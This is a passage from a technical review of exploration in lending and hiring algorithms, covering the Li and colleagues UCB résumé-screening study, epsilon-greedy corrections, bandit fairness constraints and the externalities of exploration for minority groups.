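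Small groups may still provide too little data for the algorithm to correct its estimates. In a similar test on census data, where the task was to predict who earns more than 50,000 dollars, the non-White group contained only 1,080 high earners, and the data ran out before the algorithm had finished correcting its estimate for them. Lowering the cut-off for a disadvantaged group can also slow the learning, because it raises the floor. If the typical defaulter scores 600, lowering the cut-off from 650 to 630 raises the floor from 550 to 570, so the lender sees a narrower range of people.

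### Small loans as trials

A lender that finds a full loan too risky can offer a small one, or a credit card with a low limit. The South African lender did something similar with all its customers. Its median loan in the experiment was only 127 dollars, and borrowers who repaid could later borrow more at lower prices.

Small loans cost less when they fail, but they are also less informative, because some people who would default on a large loan manage to repay a small one. Yang and colleagues call the probability that such a person repays γ and set it to 0.5 in their experiments. Of the 37 exploratory borrowers in the example above, only 10 would repay a full loan. If all 37 got small loans instead, about 24 would repay, and a lender that assumed those 24 would also repay full loans would be far too optimistic. The lender could measure γ by giving full loans to a few of the 37, and then correct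 for the difference.

Yang and colleagues prove, for a lender that explores in one period and uses what it has learned in the next, that small loans correct the estimates more slowly than full ones. They also give a condition under which small loans are cheaper overall:

(1 − N₂/N₁) · (L·d − M·g) ≥ S·(1 − γ)·d

Here N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of applicants in the two periods, and d and g are the shares of applicants who would default and repay. L is the loss on a large loan that defaults, S is the loss on a small one, and M is the cost of turning away a good borrower. If defaults are the larger concern (L·d > M·g), the condition can hold only if fewer people apply in the second period than in the first, which few lenders would plan for. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, and small loans also cost less in simulations with 500 applicants in each period.

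### Which groups gain from exploration

Random samples from real lenders are usually too small to show how exploration affects each group. Lee and colleagues used a simulation, in which researchers know whether every applicant would have repaid, to study whether a lender should explore more where its predictions are less certain. Suppose the cut-off is a 75 percent chance of repayment and two applicants each have a predicted chance of 70 percent. If the margin of error is 3 points for the first and 10 for the second, only the second could be above the cut-off and is therefore eligible for an exploratory loan. People from groups with little credit history tend to have wider margins, so this rule would make them eligible more often without using group membership.

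Lee and colleagues compared this uncertainty-based rule with four others: no exploration, random exploration, exploration that favours applicants with higher predicted repayment, and a method that also puts a value on the loans the lender refuses. Favouring higher predicted repayment was the most profitable in nearly every setting. Across many kinds of simulated bias, both that rule and the uncertainty-based one gave more consistent approval rates between groups than no exploration did. When the data contained no bias, all five performed about equally well.

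The method that values refused loans was the best at closing the gap in approvals when the recorded outcomes were biased, but the worst when the bias was in a measure of applicants' income. According to the main text, it costs little or no profit, but in the appendix it is consistently the least profitable of the five methods. This may be partly because its published formula adds the expected profit from refused loans, when it should subtract that profit as a missed opportunity. The paper is also inconsistent about which group is disadvantaged. Group 1 is the advantaged majority in the main text, but the equations in the appendix lower its scores. The results are therefore better evidence about gaps between two groups than about gains for a minority.

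Such gaps are hard to measure when outcomes are missing. Suppose that 100 people in each of two groups would repay, and that a lender approves 80 of them in one group and 40 in the other. The true gap in equality of opportunity is 40 percentage points. But a lender that looks only at its own borrowers will find no gap, because it approved every good borrower on its books. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that the gap measured this way is always zero, so telling an algorithm to minimise it has no effect.

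Predicting the missing outcomes helps only if the predictions are about equally accurate for each group. Suppose two groups contain the same share of creditworthy people, but the lender rejects 60 percent of one group and underestimates the repayment rate of those rejected by 10 percentage points. That group will then appear 6 points less creditworthy than it is. The algorithm that Valdrighi and colleagues propose therefore penalises the lender for rejecting people who are very different from anyone it has approved, which encourages it to keep lending to a wider range of applicants.

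Valdrighi and colleagues tried the algorithm on a simulated lender based on FICO data, where a borrower's score rises after repayment and falls after default. Its average gap was 3 points, compared with 30 to 41 points for four algorithms that received only the outcomes of approved loans. The fairer algorithm also earned much less. It gained about 246, compared with 625 for the algorithm that only maximised profit, after subtracting the starting balance of 1,000 included in the published rewards. A variant that refused anyone whose approval probability was below 25 percent gained 326, with a gap of 5 points. Each algorithm trained on 500,000 simulated decisions, and they acknowledge that learning by trial and error may not be feasible where decisions have serious consequences. They suggest adapting the method to learn from a lender's past records instead.

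## A résumé screener that rewards uncertainty: evidence from one large employer

The main evidence on exploration in hiring comes from Li and colleagues, who tested two screening algorithms on past job applications at a large American company. Their supervised model, which learns from examples with known outcomes, picked the applicants with the best predicted outcomes. Their UCB model added a bonus for applicants with unusual records. Both models' picks had much higher estimated hiring rates than the recruiters' picks. But compared with the recruiters' picks, the share of Black and Hispanic applicants was less than half as large among the supervised model's picks and more than twice as large among the UCB model's. These results are hypothetical because neither model decided who got a real interview. Li and colleagues published the paper in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2026, six years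 after the first working paper.

### The decision and the data

The company hires data scientists and business, data, and financial analysts. Recruiters read online applications and decide, without meeting the applicants, who gets a first interview. The data cover 88,666 applications from January 2016 to April 2019, excluding campus recruiting and temporary jobs. A typical opening drew about 200 applications, which at the company's usual rates led to about eleven interviews and one hire. Black and Hispanic people made up 13 percent of applicants but under 5 percent of hires.

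Li and colleagues measured success by hires because nine in ten interviews did not lead to a hire and each interview took skilled employees away from other work.

### Two models with the same starting point

Both models began with the results of 2,617 interviews from 2016 and 2017. They used 106 details about each applicant and job, including degrees, work history, referrals, race and gender, to predict whether an interview would end in a hire. Because hires were rare, a model could have scored well by predicting failure for everyone. To prevent this, Li and colleagues trained the models on samples with equal numbers of hires and failures, which left roughly 500 people in the training data. Given one interviewee who got a job and one who did not, the supervised model ranked the hired one higher 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

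The supervised model picks the applicants with the highest predictions. The UCB model uses

score = predicted chance of a hire + 1.96 × B, where B = √((x − x̄)′ V⁻¹ (x − x̄))

Here x is the list of an applicant's details and x̄ is the average list in the data. V measures how much the details vary among the people in the data, and it grows as more people are added. B is therefore large for an applicant who differs from the average in ways that are rare in the data. The factor 1.96 is standard for a 95 percent confidence interval.

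The models then screened 39,947 applications from 2018 and early 2019. Each month, each model selected as many applicants as the recruiters had interviewed, 2,275 in total. After every 100 applications, Li and colleagues added new interview results to each model's data and refitted the model. The supervised model was thus a greedy rule that they retrained often.

A model could learn only from applicants whom the recruiters had interviewed. If it picked 50 theatre graduates and the recruiters had interviewed five of them, it got five results. Recruiters interviewed 5.7 percent of applicants in this period. If they had interviewed the models' picks at the same rate, each model would have gained about 130 results in 16 months, whereas a live system would have gained results for all 2,275 picks.

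### Whom each method picked

| Method | Asian | White | Black or Hispanic | Estimated hiring rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 58% | 29% | 13% | unknown |
| Recruiters | 57% | 34% | 9.4% | 10% |
| Supervised model | 56% | 40% | 4.2% | 32% |
| UCB model | 43% | 33% | 24.3% | 27% |
| UCB model without race or gender | 63% | 23% | 14% | slightly below 27% |
| Supervised model with a quota | 58% | 24% | 19% | about 10% |

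Out of 2,275 interviews, the recruiters gave about 214 to Black and Hispanic applicants. The supervised model would have given them 96, and the UCB model 553. Li and colleagues also built versions of both models that predicted job offers, whether or not the applicant accepted. The supervised version would have given 1 percent of its interviews to Black and Hispanic applicants, and the UCB version 15 percent.

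### Estimating the results of interviews that never took place

The shares by race are simple counts, but the hiring rates have to be estimated because most of the applicants the models picked never had an interview. Li and colleagues dealt with the missing outcomes in three ways.

One method was to look only at applicants who were interviewed. The researchers ranked them with each model, and with a third model trained to imitate the recruiters' choices, then compared the top halves of the rankings. Where the UCB and imitation models disagreed, the company had hired 17 percent of the applicants in the UCB model's top half and 6 percent of those in the imitation model's. The supervised model outperformed the imitation model by a similar margin. Where the UCB and supervised models disagreed, the figures were 11 percent for the UCB model and 8 percent for the supervised model. This method needs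 no guesses about missing outcomes, but it leaves out everyone the recruiters chose not to interview. Recruiters might be good at screening out unsuitable applicants even if they are bad at ranking the rest.

The hiring rates in the table come from a second method, which gives more weight to results from applicants who were less likely to get an interview. If a model picks an applicant who had a 2 percent chance of an interview and got one, that person's result counts 50 times, to represent that person and 49 similar people whom the recruiters passed over. The method assumes that every applicant the model picks had some chance of an interview, which was true in the data. It also assumes that recruiters did not act on useful information missing from the data. Recruiters did see a little more than the data recorded, such as a university's name rather than only its rank and region.

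Even if both assumptions hold, the estimates are imprecise because they rest on the same small overlap between the models' picks and the recruiters'. Li and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two models' hiring rates, so the gap between 32 and 27 percent may be due to chance. The rates are also poor forecasts because the number of jobs is limited. At a rate of 27 percent, eleven interviews for a single job would yield three hires, but the company could make only one. It might instead gain by interviewing fewer people, about four per hire instead of ten.

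The third method relies on the company having assigned applications at random to recruiters who varied in leniency. A recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency granted interviews 50 percent more often than one at the 25th. If recruiters were acting on useful hidden information, applicants who got past strict recruiters should have done better in interviews than those who got past lenient ones. They did not, which supports the second method.

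Li and colleagues then estimated outcomes for marginal applicants, who would get an interview from a lenient recruiter but not from a strict one. This comparison still works if recruiters have information the researchers can't see. It assumes that leniency affects hiring only through the interview, and that a lenient recruiter would interview everyone a strict one would. As a partial check, they predicted the choices of strict and lenient recruiters separately, and the two sets of predictions had a correlation of 0.69.

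| Marginal applicants | Lower half of scores | Upper half of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Hired, by UCB score | 6.3% | 8.5% |
| Hired, by supervised score | 5.6% | 8.5% |
| Black or Hispanic, by UCB score | 6.9% | 9.8% |
| Black or Hispanic, by supervised score | 13.9% | 4.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that following the UCB scores in borderline cases would improve both hiring rates and diversity. But the first three differences are only two to three points, and combining the published standard errors as if the two halves were independent gives each a margin of error of five to six points, so all three could be due to chance. Only the last difference is clearly real. The leniency data therefore confirm that the supervised model disfavoured Black and Hispanic applicants, but provide little evidence about whether either model found better ones. The comparison among interviewed applicants is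 still the best evidence on that question.

### Why unusual records score higher

The bonus is easiest to understand with a single yes-or-no detail, such as whether someone attended a community college. Suppose the model has data on 1,000 people.

| People in the data with the detail | Bonus for an applicant with it | Bonus for an applicant without it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| 200 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
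| 500 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

If 50 people have the detail, an applicant who has it and whose predicted chance is 0.40 scores 0.67. That is higher than the 0.61 scored by an applicant without the detail whose predicted chance is 0.60.

The study's bonus combined all 106 details, and Black and Hispanic applicants received slightly larger bonuses on average. This was partly because few people in the data were Black or Hispanic, and partly because race was correlated with other unusual details. A slightly larger bonus can greatly increase a group's chance of being interviewed when only the top few percent of applicants are selected. For example, if two groups have the same bell-shaped distribution of scores and 5.7 percent of each score high enough for an interview, raising one group's scores by 0.3 standard deviations increases its percentage to 10.

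The formula does not take disadvantage into account, so the bonus helps an under-represented group only if its members are unusual in the model's data. It did little for women, who were a third of applicants and therefore not rare in the data. Women received 38 percent of interviews under the UCB model, compared with 41 percent under the supervised model and 34 percent under the recruiters. White or Asian applicants can also receive large bonuses if their education and careers are varied enough. At a company that had mostly interviewed women, the same formula would favour men.

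When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from the UCB model, as an employer might do for legal reasons, the Asian share of interviews rose from 43 to 63 percent. The original model had given Asian applicants small bonuses because their race was a very common detail. Without race, the model gave more weight to their less common education and work records. It could also no longer give them less credit than others for attending a highly ranked university, as the original model had done. The Black and Hispanic share fell to 14 percent. It was still above the recruiters' 9.4 percent, probably because the model kept other details correlated with race.

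### Quotas

A quota is a more direct way to change who gets interviews. Li and colleagues made the supervised model pick applicants roughly in proportion to each group's share of the applicant pool, and its estimated hiring rate fell from 32 to about 10 percent. They attribute the drop to applying the quota rigidly to every 100 applications, which forced the model to pick about one Black or Hispanic applicant from each batch, whether it contained several strong ones or none. The UCB model picked more Black and Hispanic applicants on average but varied the number.

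This explanation can account for only a small part of the drop. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 19 percent of the quota model's picks. Even if none of them would have got a job, the average would have fallen only to about 26 percent, provided the other picks were as good as before. For the average to fall to 10 percent, the White and Asian picks must also have become much worse, and there is no obvious reason why a quota would cause that. Noise in the weighting method may explain some of the remaining drop. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that quotas lower quality.

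### What happens as data accumulate

The bonus shrinks as the model gets data on more people with unusual records. In the example with 1,000 people, interviewing 150 more applicants with the rare detail would raise their number from 50 to 200 and cut the bonus from 0.27 to 0.13. After that, the prediction matters more than the bonus. If the new interviewees do well, the model keeps picking people like them because their predicted chance of success is now higher. If they do badly, their share of the people picked falls again.

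The share of Black and Hispanic applicants among the UCB model's picks showed no clear decline over the 16 months. Li and colleagues suggest that these applicants had done well enough to keep the model from lowering its predictions for them. But recruiters had probably interviewed only 20 to 30 of the 553 Black and Hispanic applicants it picked. Results from that few interviews could hardly have changed the model's predictions or eliminated the bonus, so the share might have stayed level regardless of the applicants' quality.

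Li and colleagues therefore simulated larger changes, inventing an outcome for every applicant so that the models could learn from all their picks. In one simulation, Black applicants' chance of getting a job after an interview rose steadily during 2018 until it reached 100 percent. The UCB model adapted quickly and ended up picking almost only Black applicants. The supervised model took much longer to do the same because it had picked so few Black applicants at the start. When White or Asian applicants' chances rose instead, the supervised model learned much faster because it was already picking many of them.

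In the opposite test, the simulation steadily lowered the quality of Black or Hispanic applicants. The UCB model selected far fewer of them but kept selecting a few, which would let it detect any later change. These simulated changes are far larger than anything a real employer is likely to see in a year, and smaller ones would take longer to detect.

### Getting the job and doing it well

Because the models count a hire as a success, they would learn from unfair interviews. If interviewers marked down Black applicants, the UCB model would select more of them for interviews at first, record more failures and then learn to avoid them. Faw and colleagues found the same weakness in UCB when ratings are biased.

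The company could supply few records of how people performed once hired. Among 233 employees with promotion data, those with higher UCB scores were more likely to be promoted. Among 180 with performance ratings, the UCB score had no clear relation to getting the top rating, and people with higher scores from the model that imitated recruiters were less likely to get it. Both samples include only people the company hired, so they can't show how other applicants would have performed. But they give some reason to doubt that recruiters were passing over easy hires to find better workers.

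The benefit to one employer might also shrink if others copied its approach. An exploring firm gains by finding strong applicants whom its competitors overlook, but Li and colleagues note that firms would compete for the same people if they all explored.

### Screening tools in use

Surveys cited by Li and colleagues show that screening software is common. In a 2020 survey, 41 percent of American firms used algorithms to predict how well a worker would fit a job. Job sites such as LinkedIn and ZipRecruiter also rank applicants for employers that have not bought their own screening tool.

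Much résumé-screening software learns less about overlooked applicants than the supervised model in the study did. One common approach trains the software to predict whether a recruiter would grant an interview, so it learns to copy recruiters. Another counts every applicant who wasn't interviewed as a failure, much as some lenders label every rejected applicant a defaulter.

*Making the Cut* (Schumann, Lang and colleagues, 2019) had already proposed exploring in hiring, using a bandit method for interviewing in several stages, although Li and colleagues write that nobody had applied or studied bandit methods of their kind in this setting. No live use of such methods seems to have been documented, but outsiders rarely get to see hiring algorithms in use. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) describes itself as the first study to observe one vendor's live decisions across multiple employers.

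No replication with another employer's records seems to exist either, although Li and colleagues have made their data and code available. They say the ideal test would be an experiment that randomly assigns the screening method. If the true hiring rates were 10 percent for recruiters and 27 percent for the UCB model, about 80 interviews per method would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. This company conducted enough interviews for both methods in a little over a month. Testing whether exploration reduces quality would mean telling 27 percent from 32 percent, which would take about 1,300 interviews per method, or a year and a half of the company's interviews.

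## Corrections to the rule: reweighting, optimism and guaranteed shares

Epsilon-greedy comes to avoid options with variable results because it nearly stops collecting data on them after bad results. Haupt and Narayanan propose two corrections that keep the random exploration and change only the score used to rank the options. Other researchers restrict the choices directly, for example by guaranteeing every option a minimum share of them.

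### Weighting results by choice probability

Reweighted epsilon-greedy gives more weight to results from choices that were unlikely when the system made them. It scores an option by

score = (1/N) · Σ r/√π

where N is how many times the system has chosen the option, r is each reward and π is the choice probability at that moment.

In the earlier example, the certain option always yields 0 and the risky one yields +1 or −1. At ε = 0.1, the system picks the risky option with probability 0.95 while its total is above zero and 0.05 while it is below. With the new weights, each move is 1/√0.05, or 4.47, long while the total is below zero and 1.03 long while it is above. The variance added per round is the probability of a move times its squared length, which is 0.05 × 20 = 1 below zero and 0.95 × 1.05 = 1 above. The total now spreads equally fast on both sides, so it is as likely to be above zero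 as below.

Dividing by π instead of √π overcorrects. The table uses the same random-walk formula as the earlier figures for a fixed ε.

| Each reward divided by | Weight when ahead | Weight when behind | Variance per round, ahead and behind | Risky option ahead | Risky option chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary rule) | 1 | 1 | 0.95 and 0.05 | 19% | 22% |
| √π | 1.03 | 4.47 | 1 and 1 | 50% | 50% |
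| π | 1.05 | 20 | 1.05 and 20 | 81% | 78% |

Full weighting does give unbiased estimates, provided the system divides the weighted total by the number of rounds. Suppose 90 percent of some borrowers repay and each round gives them a 5 percent chance of a loan. In 1,000 rounds they get about 50 loans and repay 45. Each repayment counts 20 times, and 45 × 20 / 1,000 is 0.9, the true rate. (Haupt and Narayanan's version divides by N, which is not strictly unbiased, but in this example that has no effect on which option leads.)

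The risky option's estimate can be right on average and still be higher than the other option's 81 percent of the time, because it is higher by small amounts and lower by amounts about four times as large. The rule depends only on which estimate is higher, so it chooses the risky option too often, as it did in Haupt and Narayanan's simulation.

Heavy weights also waste data. If an option has 950 results from rounds when it was ahead and 50 from rounds when it was behind, square-root weights make the average about as precise as one from 720 equally weighted results. Full weights reduce that to 190. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (2019) includes a similar square-root scheme, in which every observation contributes the same amount of variance. In a simulation with two equally good options, *Statistical Inference with M-Estimators on Adaptively Collected Data*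 (2021) found that square-root weights brought the test statistic much closer to the bell curve that ordinary significance tests assume.

### Where reweighting fails

Haupt and Narayanan prove that, if the system explores enough, the square-root rule is risk-neutral between two options that both average zero, one of which is certain. Their 2026 version gives the exploration rate as ε = t^(1/2+κ), with κ between 0 and ½. This rate grows above 1, so it cannot be a probability. The proof and the simulations, which use t^(−0.49), suggest that the intended rate is t^(−1/2+κ).

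With ε = 1/t, the rule in their simulation still favoured the certain option. An exploratory result in round 1,000 has a weight of about 45. If the rewards lie between −1 and 1, the total is typically around 18, so one result can outweigh all the earlier ones combined. The variance is theoretically equal above and below zero, but below zero it comes from a few very large results. With ε = t^(−0.49), the weight in round 1,000 is below 8, and it keeps shrinking relative to the total. The proof's main step requires only that ε shrink more slowly than 1/t, so it also covers a lender that always sets aside a tenth of its decisions for exploration.

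The restriction to two options matters more. With equal variance, each risky option is ahead of the certain one half the time. If there are two risky options, the certain one leads only when both are behind, which happens in a quarter of rounds rather than the third that an even split would require. With three risky options, it leads in only an eighth of rounds, so the rule has become risk-loving.

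Haupt and Narayanan got the opposite result in their own test, where they added a third option that always yields −1. The rule chose the certain option more often than the risky one. The proof doesn't explain this, since the third option never ranks first and the risky one should still rank first half the time in the long run. The run may have been too short.

Dividing by N gives the formula another weakness. Suppose a firm records costs as negative rewards, and workers from agency A cost 1 on average while those from agency B cost 2. If ε = 0.1 and B takes the lead through early luck, B's results count as about −2.05 on average and A's exploratory results as about −4.47. A then looks worse than B, and the firm stays with B indefinitely. When Haupt and Narayanan tested whether the rule finds the best option, all their options had positive averages. In that case, the same distortion makes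 neglected options look better, which helps them get chosen again. Dividing by the sum of the weights would remove the flaw. The theorem would then hold for any common average, because adding a constant to every reward would no longer change the ranking.

### Adding a bonus for scarce data

Optimistic epsilon-greedy leaves the recorded average alone and adds a bonus:

score = average reward + ρ·√(ln t / N)

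With ρ = √2 this is the UCB score, and the system still picks at random with probability ε.

Suppose two options are equally good and after 1,000 rounds the system has 900 results for one and 100 for the other. At ρ = 2 the bonuses are 0.18 and 0.53, so the system chooses the less-tried option next unless its average is at least 0.35 below the other's. For rewards spread evenly between −1 and 1, the standard error of 100 results is about 0.06, so chance alone almost never produces such a gap. At ρ = 0.02 the bonuses differ by only 0.0035, and even a little noise outweighs that difference.

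The simulations agree. At ρ = 2, Haupt and Narayanan compared a steadier and a more variable option with the same average, alongside a clearly worse one. The rule split its choices about evenly between the two good options, whether their average was 0 or 0.5. At ρ = 0.02, with a certain option in place of the steadier one, it favoured the certain option. (The figure's caption describes the ρ = 2 runs as favouring the safer option, but the text and the panel headings both call them risk-neutral.)

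Unlike reweighting, optimism works for any number of equally good options. The theorem requires ρ to exceed some threshold above 1 and ε to shrink to zero. The speed at which ε shrinks doesn't matter, because the bonus itself keeps the system exploring. The proof adapts a result about UCB from *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms* (Kalvit and Zeevi, 2021). UCB eventually divides its choices evenly among the best options if the rest are clearly worse. Thompson sampling does not, although it is also good at finding the best option.

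The right ρ depends on the units of the reward. If a lender gains 100 dollars or loses 900 on each loan, its rewards are 1,000 times as spread out as they would be if it recorded repayment as 0 or 1. It would need ρ = 2,000 to get the effect that ρ = 2 has with 0/1 rewards, and at ρ = 2 its algorithm would behave almost like ordinary epsilon-greedy.

A larger ρ loses more repayments when the options differ. If 90 percent of one kind of borrower repay and 80 percent of another, the bonus at ρ = 2 sends about 1,350 of the first 10,000 loans to the worse kind, which loses about 135 repayments. At ρ = √2, about 880 loans go to the worse kind and about 88 repayments are lost. Epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 would lose about 50 repayments per 10,000 loans once it had found the better kind, but it has no safeguard against favoring one of two equally good kinds.

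### Never favouring the worse applicant

Both repairs aim at an even split in the long run, which is little comfort to someone who applies in the first year. Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, set a condition for every round. A rule is δ-fair if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds throughout:

the chance of choosing i exceeds the chance of choosing j only if i's true average reward is higher

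Equally good options must therefore have equal chances from the first round, which makes the condition a stricter form of risk neutrality. It still allows a lower approval rate for a group whose members repay less often, as long as the lender never favours a worse applicant over a better one.

A lender that knew every repayment rate could satisfy this at no cost by choosing the best option. A lender that is still learning must give options equal chances until it has enough evidence to rank them. Joseph and colleagues' algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each option and links any two whose intervals overlap. Suppose the intervals for four kinds of loan are:

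- A: 70 to 80 percent
- B: 62 to 72 percent
- C: 55 to 64 percent
- D: 30 to 45 percent

The lender cannot yet favour A over B or B over C, so it must give all three the same chance, a third of the loans each, even though A is clearly better than C. D has no link to the others, and the lender drops it permanently.

Such chains can greatly increase regret. With k options, the bound on regret over T rounds grows roughly as √(k³T), compared with √(kT) without the constraint, so with ten options the constraint makes the bound about ten times as large. Joseph and colleagues prove that no fair rule can avoid the cubic dependence. In their hard case, the success rates climb from about one third to two thirds in small steps, and neighbouring options are sometimes exactly equal. With ten options, a step is 3.3 percentage points. An ordinary significance test would need about 3,500 results from each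 option to detect it reliably, so the lender would have to choose at random for some 35,000 rounds.

If repayment depends on a weighted sum of applicants' details, a fair rule can still learn at a reasonable pace. *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (2016) extends the method to choosing several applicants at once. But if people repay only when they meet every condition on an unknown list, such as a degree, a clean driving record and no earlier default, the time a fair rule needs to learn can grow exponentially with the number of possible conditions.

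*Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the strongest recent result on this definition, and it is much more encouraging. The paper requires the correct ordering for every possible applicant profile, including ones that never turn up. For weighted-sum models, it shows that this requirement raises the best achievable regret from order log T to order log² T. At 10,000 rounds the extra factor is about 9, ignoring constants. The setting is easier than the hard case of 2016, because near-ties must be rare and every option must be clearly the best choice for some share of applicants. A kind of loan that is never the best choice for anyone would break the second assumption.

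Zhang and Wang also show that tampering with a few recorded rewards can make the rule treat equals unequally for a long time while barely changing regret. A firm that monitors only its profits could miss this.

### Guaranteed minimum shares

A simpler restriction reserves a fraction of the choices for each option. Patil, Ghalme and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Fairness in the Stochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problem*, require that after every round t the system has chosen option i at least

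⌊rᵢ·t⌋ − α

times, where rᵢ is the guaranteed share, α is a tolerance and the brackets mean rounding down. With a 10 percent share and no tolerance, an option has at least 10 choices after 100 rounds and 100 after 1,000. Before each decision, the algorithm checks whether any option has fallen too far behind. If so, it picks the one furthest behind, and otherwise any ordinary bandit rule decides.

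The guarantee prevents the algorithm from underestimating an option forever, because data on every option keep arriving. The measured loss depends on the policy used for comparison. Suppose 80 percent of one group of borrowers repay and 60 percent of another, and the second group is guaranteed 10 percent of loans. Over 20,000 loans, the second group gets 2,000, which results in 400 fewer repayments than always lending to the first. Patil and colleagues instead measure regret against the best policy that honours the guarantee, and UCB falls short of that policy by less than one repayment. Both figures are correct, but a lender deciding whether to adopt the guarantee needs the first, which grows in proportion to the number of loans.

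If two kinds are equally good, guaranteeing each 10 percent of choices leaves the remaining 80 percent to the underlying rule and any tilt it has. Fixed shares also do not depend on quality. In tests reported in *Meritocratic Fairness via K-Shapley Values in Budgeted Combinatorial Bandits with Full-Bandit Feedback* (2026), an algorithm with fixed minimum shares chose options at rates that did not match their contribution to the reward. And a guarantee can violate Joseph and colleagues' condition, because when it forces the choice of a worse option, the better one has no chance of being chosen in that round.

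### Similar applicants, early applicants and groups

Three papers from 2026 define fairness in other ways. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits*, require similar applicants to have similar chances:

|p(x) − p(x′)| ≤ L · distance between x and x′

where p(x) is the chance of approval for an applicant with details x, and a smaller L means a stricter rule. Suppose credit scores from 300 to 850 are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and L = 10. The chance of approval can then rise from 0 to 1 over no less than 55 points. With a lottery centred on 650, an applicant with 640 has a 32 percent chance and one with 660 a 68 percent chance, whereas a fixed cut-off would refuse the first and approve the second.

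The lottery produces data from just below the cut-off, much as bounded exploration does. Xue and colleagues show that a greedy rule with this constraint needs no other exploration if applicants' details vary continuously. But the best shape for the lottery is hard to learn when applicants have many details. A hundredfold increase in rounds multiplies the regret bound by 10 with up to three details, 22 with four and 60 with ten. With the 106 details in the résumé study, it would multiply the bound by 96, so the bound on average loss per decision would hardly fall. These figures exclude the permanent loss from approving some applicants who are expected to be unprofitable.

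*Price of Fairness in Bandits* (Sarkar, Dutta and Chowdhury, 2026) aims to protect the people who arrive early, when the system knows least. It replaces the ordinary average over rounds with one that gives more weight to the worst rounds, and a parameter q sets how much more. With k options and T rounds, the paper proves that the best achievable regret per round grows as √(k^q/T) when q is above 1, compared with √(k/T) for the ordinary average. For ten options and q = 2, the regret is about three times as large. The algorithm looks for an option whose average reward is clearly above zero, then alternates it with riskier trials. The proof assumes that no option has a negative average reward, so it doesn't cover loans that lose money on average.

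Kher, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, deal with social groups directly. Their options are whole decision models, and Thompson sampling looks for the one with the highest value of

accuracy − λ · (gap between groups) − cost of using the model

where λ says how much accuracy the firm would give up for a smaller gap. With λ = 0.5 and equal costs, a model that is 87 percent accurate with a gap of 5 points beats one that is 90 percent accurate with a gap of 20. Part of the regret bound grows with one over the square root of the smallest group's share, so it is five times as large for a group of 1 percent as for a group of 25 percent. The method allows for outcomes that arrive late, but a refused loan's outcome never arrives, so a lender would first have to solve the selective-labels problem.

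### Choosing a correction

| Method | What the firm needs | Main cost | Bias it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root weights | Recorded choice probabilities, steady exploration, only two options | Somewhat less precise averages | Tilt between equally good options |
| Full weights | Recorded choice probabilities | Much less precise averages, tilt toward risk | Estimates that are wrong on average |
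| Optimism | Counts of past choices, a ρ that fits the reward's scale | More choices of worse options | Tilt between equally good options |
| Never favouring the worse (Joseph and colleagues) | Valid confidence intervals for every option | Long periods of equal chances | The same tilt, from the first round |
| Minimum shares (Patil and colleagues) | A share fixed in advance | A loss on every guaranteed choice of a worse option | Exclusion of a group, if the options are groups |
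| Similar chances (Xue and colleagues) | An agreed measure of similarity | A permanent lottery near the cut-off | Unequal treatment of similar people |
| Accuracy minus group gap (Kher and colleagues) | Group membership, outcomes for everyone, a value for λ | Slow learning about small groups | Unequal treatment of groups |

For a lender that only approves or refuses and already explores at random, square-root weighting is the cheapest correction because it requires no additional loans. An employer comparing many kinds of applicant would do better with optimism. The two are hard to combine because UCB, an optimistic method, on its own makes each choice with probability 0 or 1, which leaves no intermediate probabilities to use for reweighting. Biased ratings remain a problem, because if supervisors underrate one group, even Joseph and colleagues' rule will eventually treat that group as worse.

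## Who bears the cost of exploration

A firm that explores gives some people worse decisions than its existing data would support, so that it can learn to make better decisions about others later. More exploration is therefore not automatically fairer.

*The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) applies the economic idea of an externality, a side effect that one party imposes on another, to learning systems. When a system passes over the option that looks best now, the present user risks a worse outcome for the benefit of future users alone. A large group can also leave a small one worse off by changing which options the system has data about.

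### How a majority's data can harm a minority

In one model, a system serves a majority and a minority, and the same formula links people's details to rewards in both groups. One policy is therefore best for everybody, so any harm must come from the learning process. Minority regret is how much less reward minority users get than they would under that policy. The group externality is minority regret when the system serves only the minority, minus minority regret when it serves both groups, so it is negative if the majority's presence makes the minority worse off.

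Their example is a navigation system that sends drivers over one of two bridges. Of a million drivers, the 950,000 in the majority can reach only the top bridge. Of the 50,000 in the minority, 47,500 can reach only the bottom bridge and 2,500 can use either. The bridges give average rewards of 0.5 and 0.499, but the system isn't told which is better. A UCB rule sends the drivers who can use either bridge to the one with less data. The table gives the bonuses after the first tenth of the drivers, using the UCB formula from the small-lender example.

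| Users | Top bridge: trips, bonus | Bottom bridge: trips, bonus | Drivers with a choice take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 95,000, 0.016 | 5,000, 0.068 | the bottom bridge |
| Minority only | 250, 0.261 | 4,750, 0.060 | the top bridge |

The majority's presence harms the minority if the top bridge is better and helps it if the bottom one is. A lender offering two kinds of loan could face the same situation if most customers qualify for only one kind and a few minority customers qualify for both.

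Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can match the better of the two results in both cases. If each reward is 0 or 1, the standard error of the difference between the bridges is about 0.0023 even after a million trips, more than twice the true difference. An algorithm therefore can't tell the cases apart, and whatever it does with the 2,500 drivers will be a mistake in one of the two cases. When UCB serves the minority alone and the top bridge is better, it does well by luck, because it has little data on that bridge.

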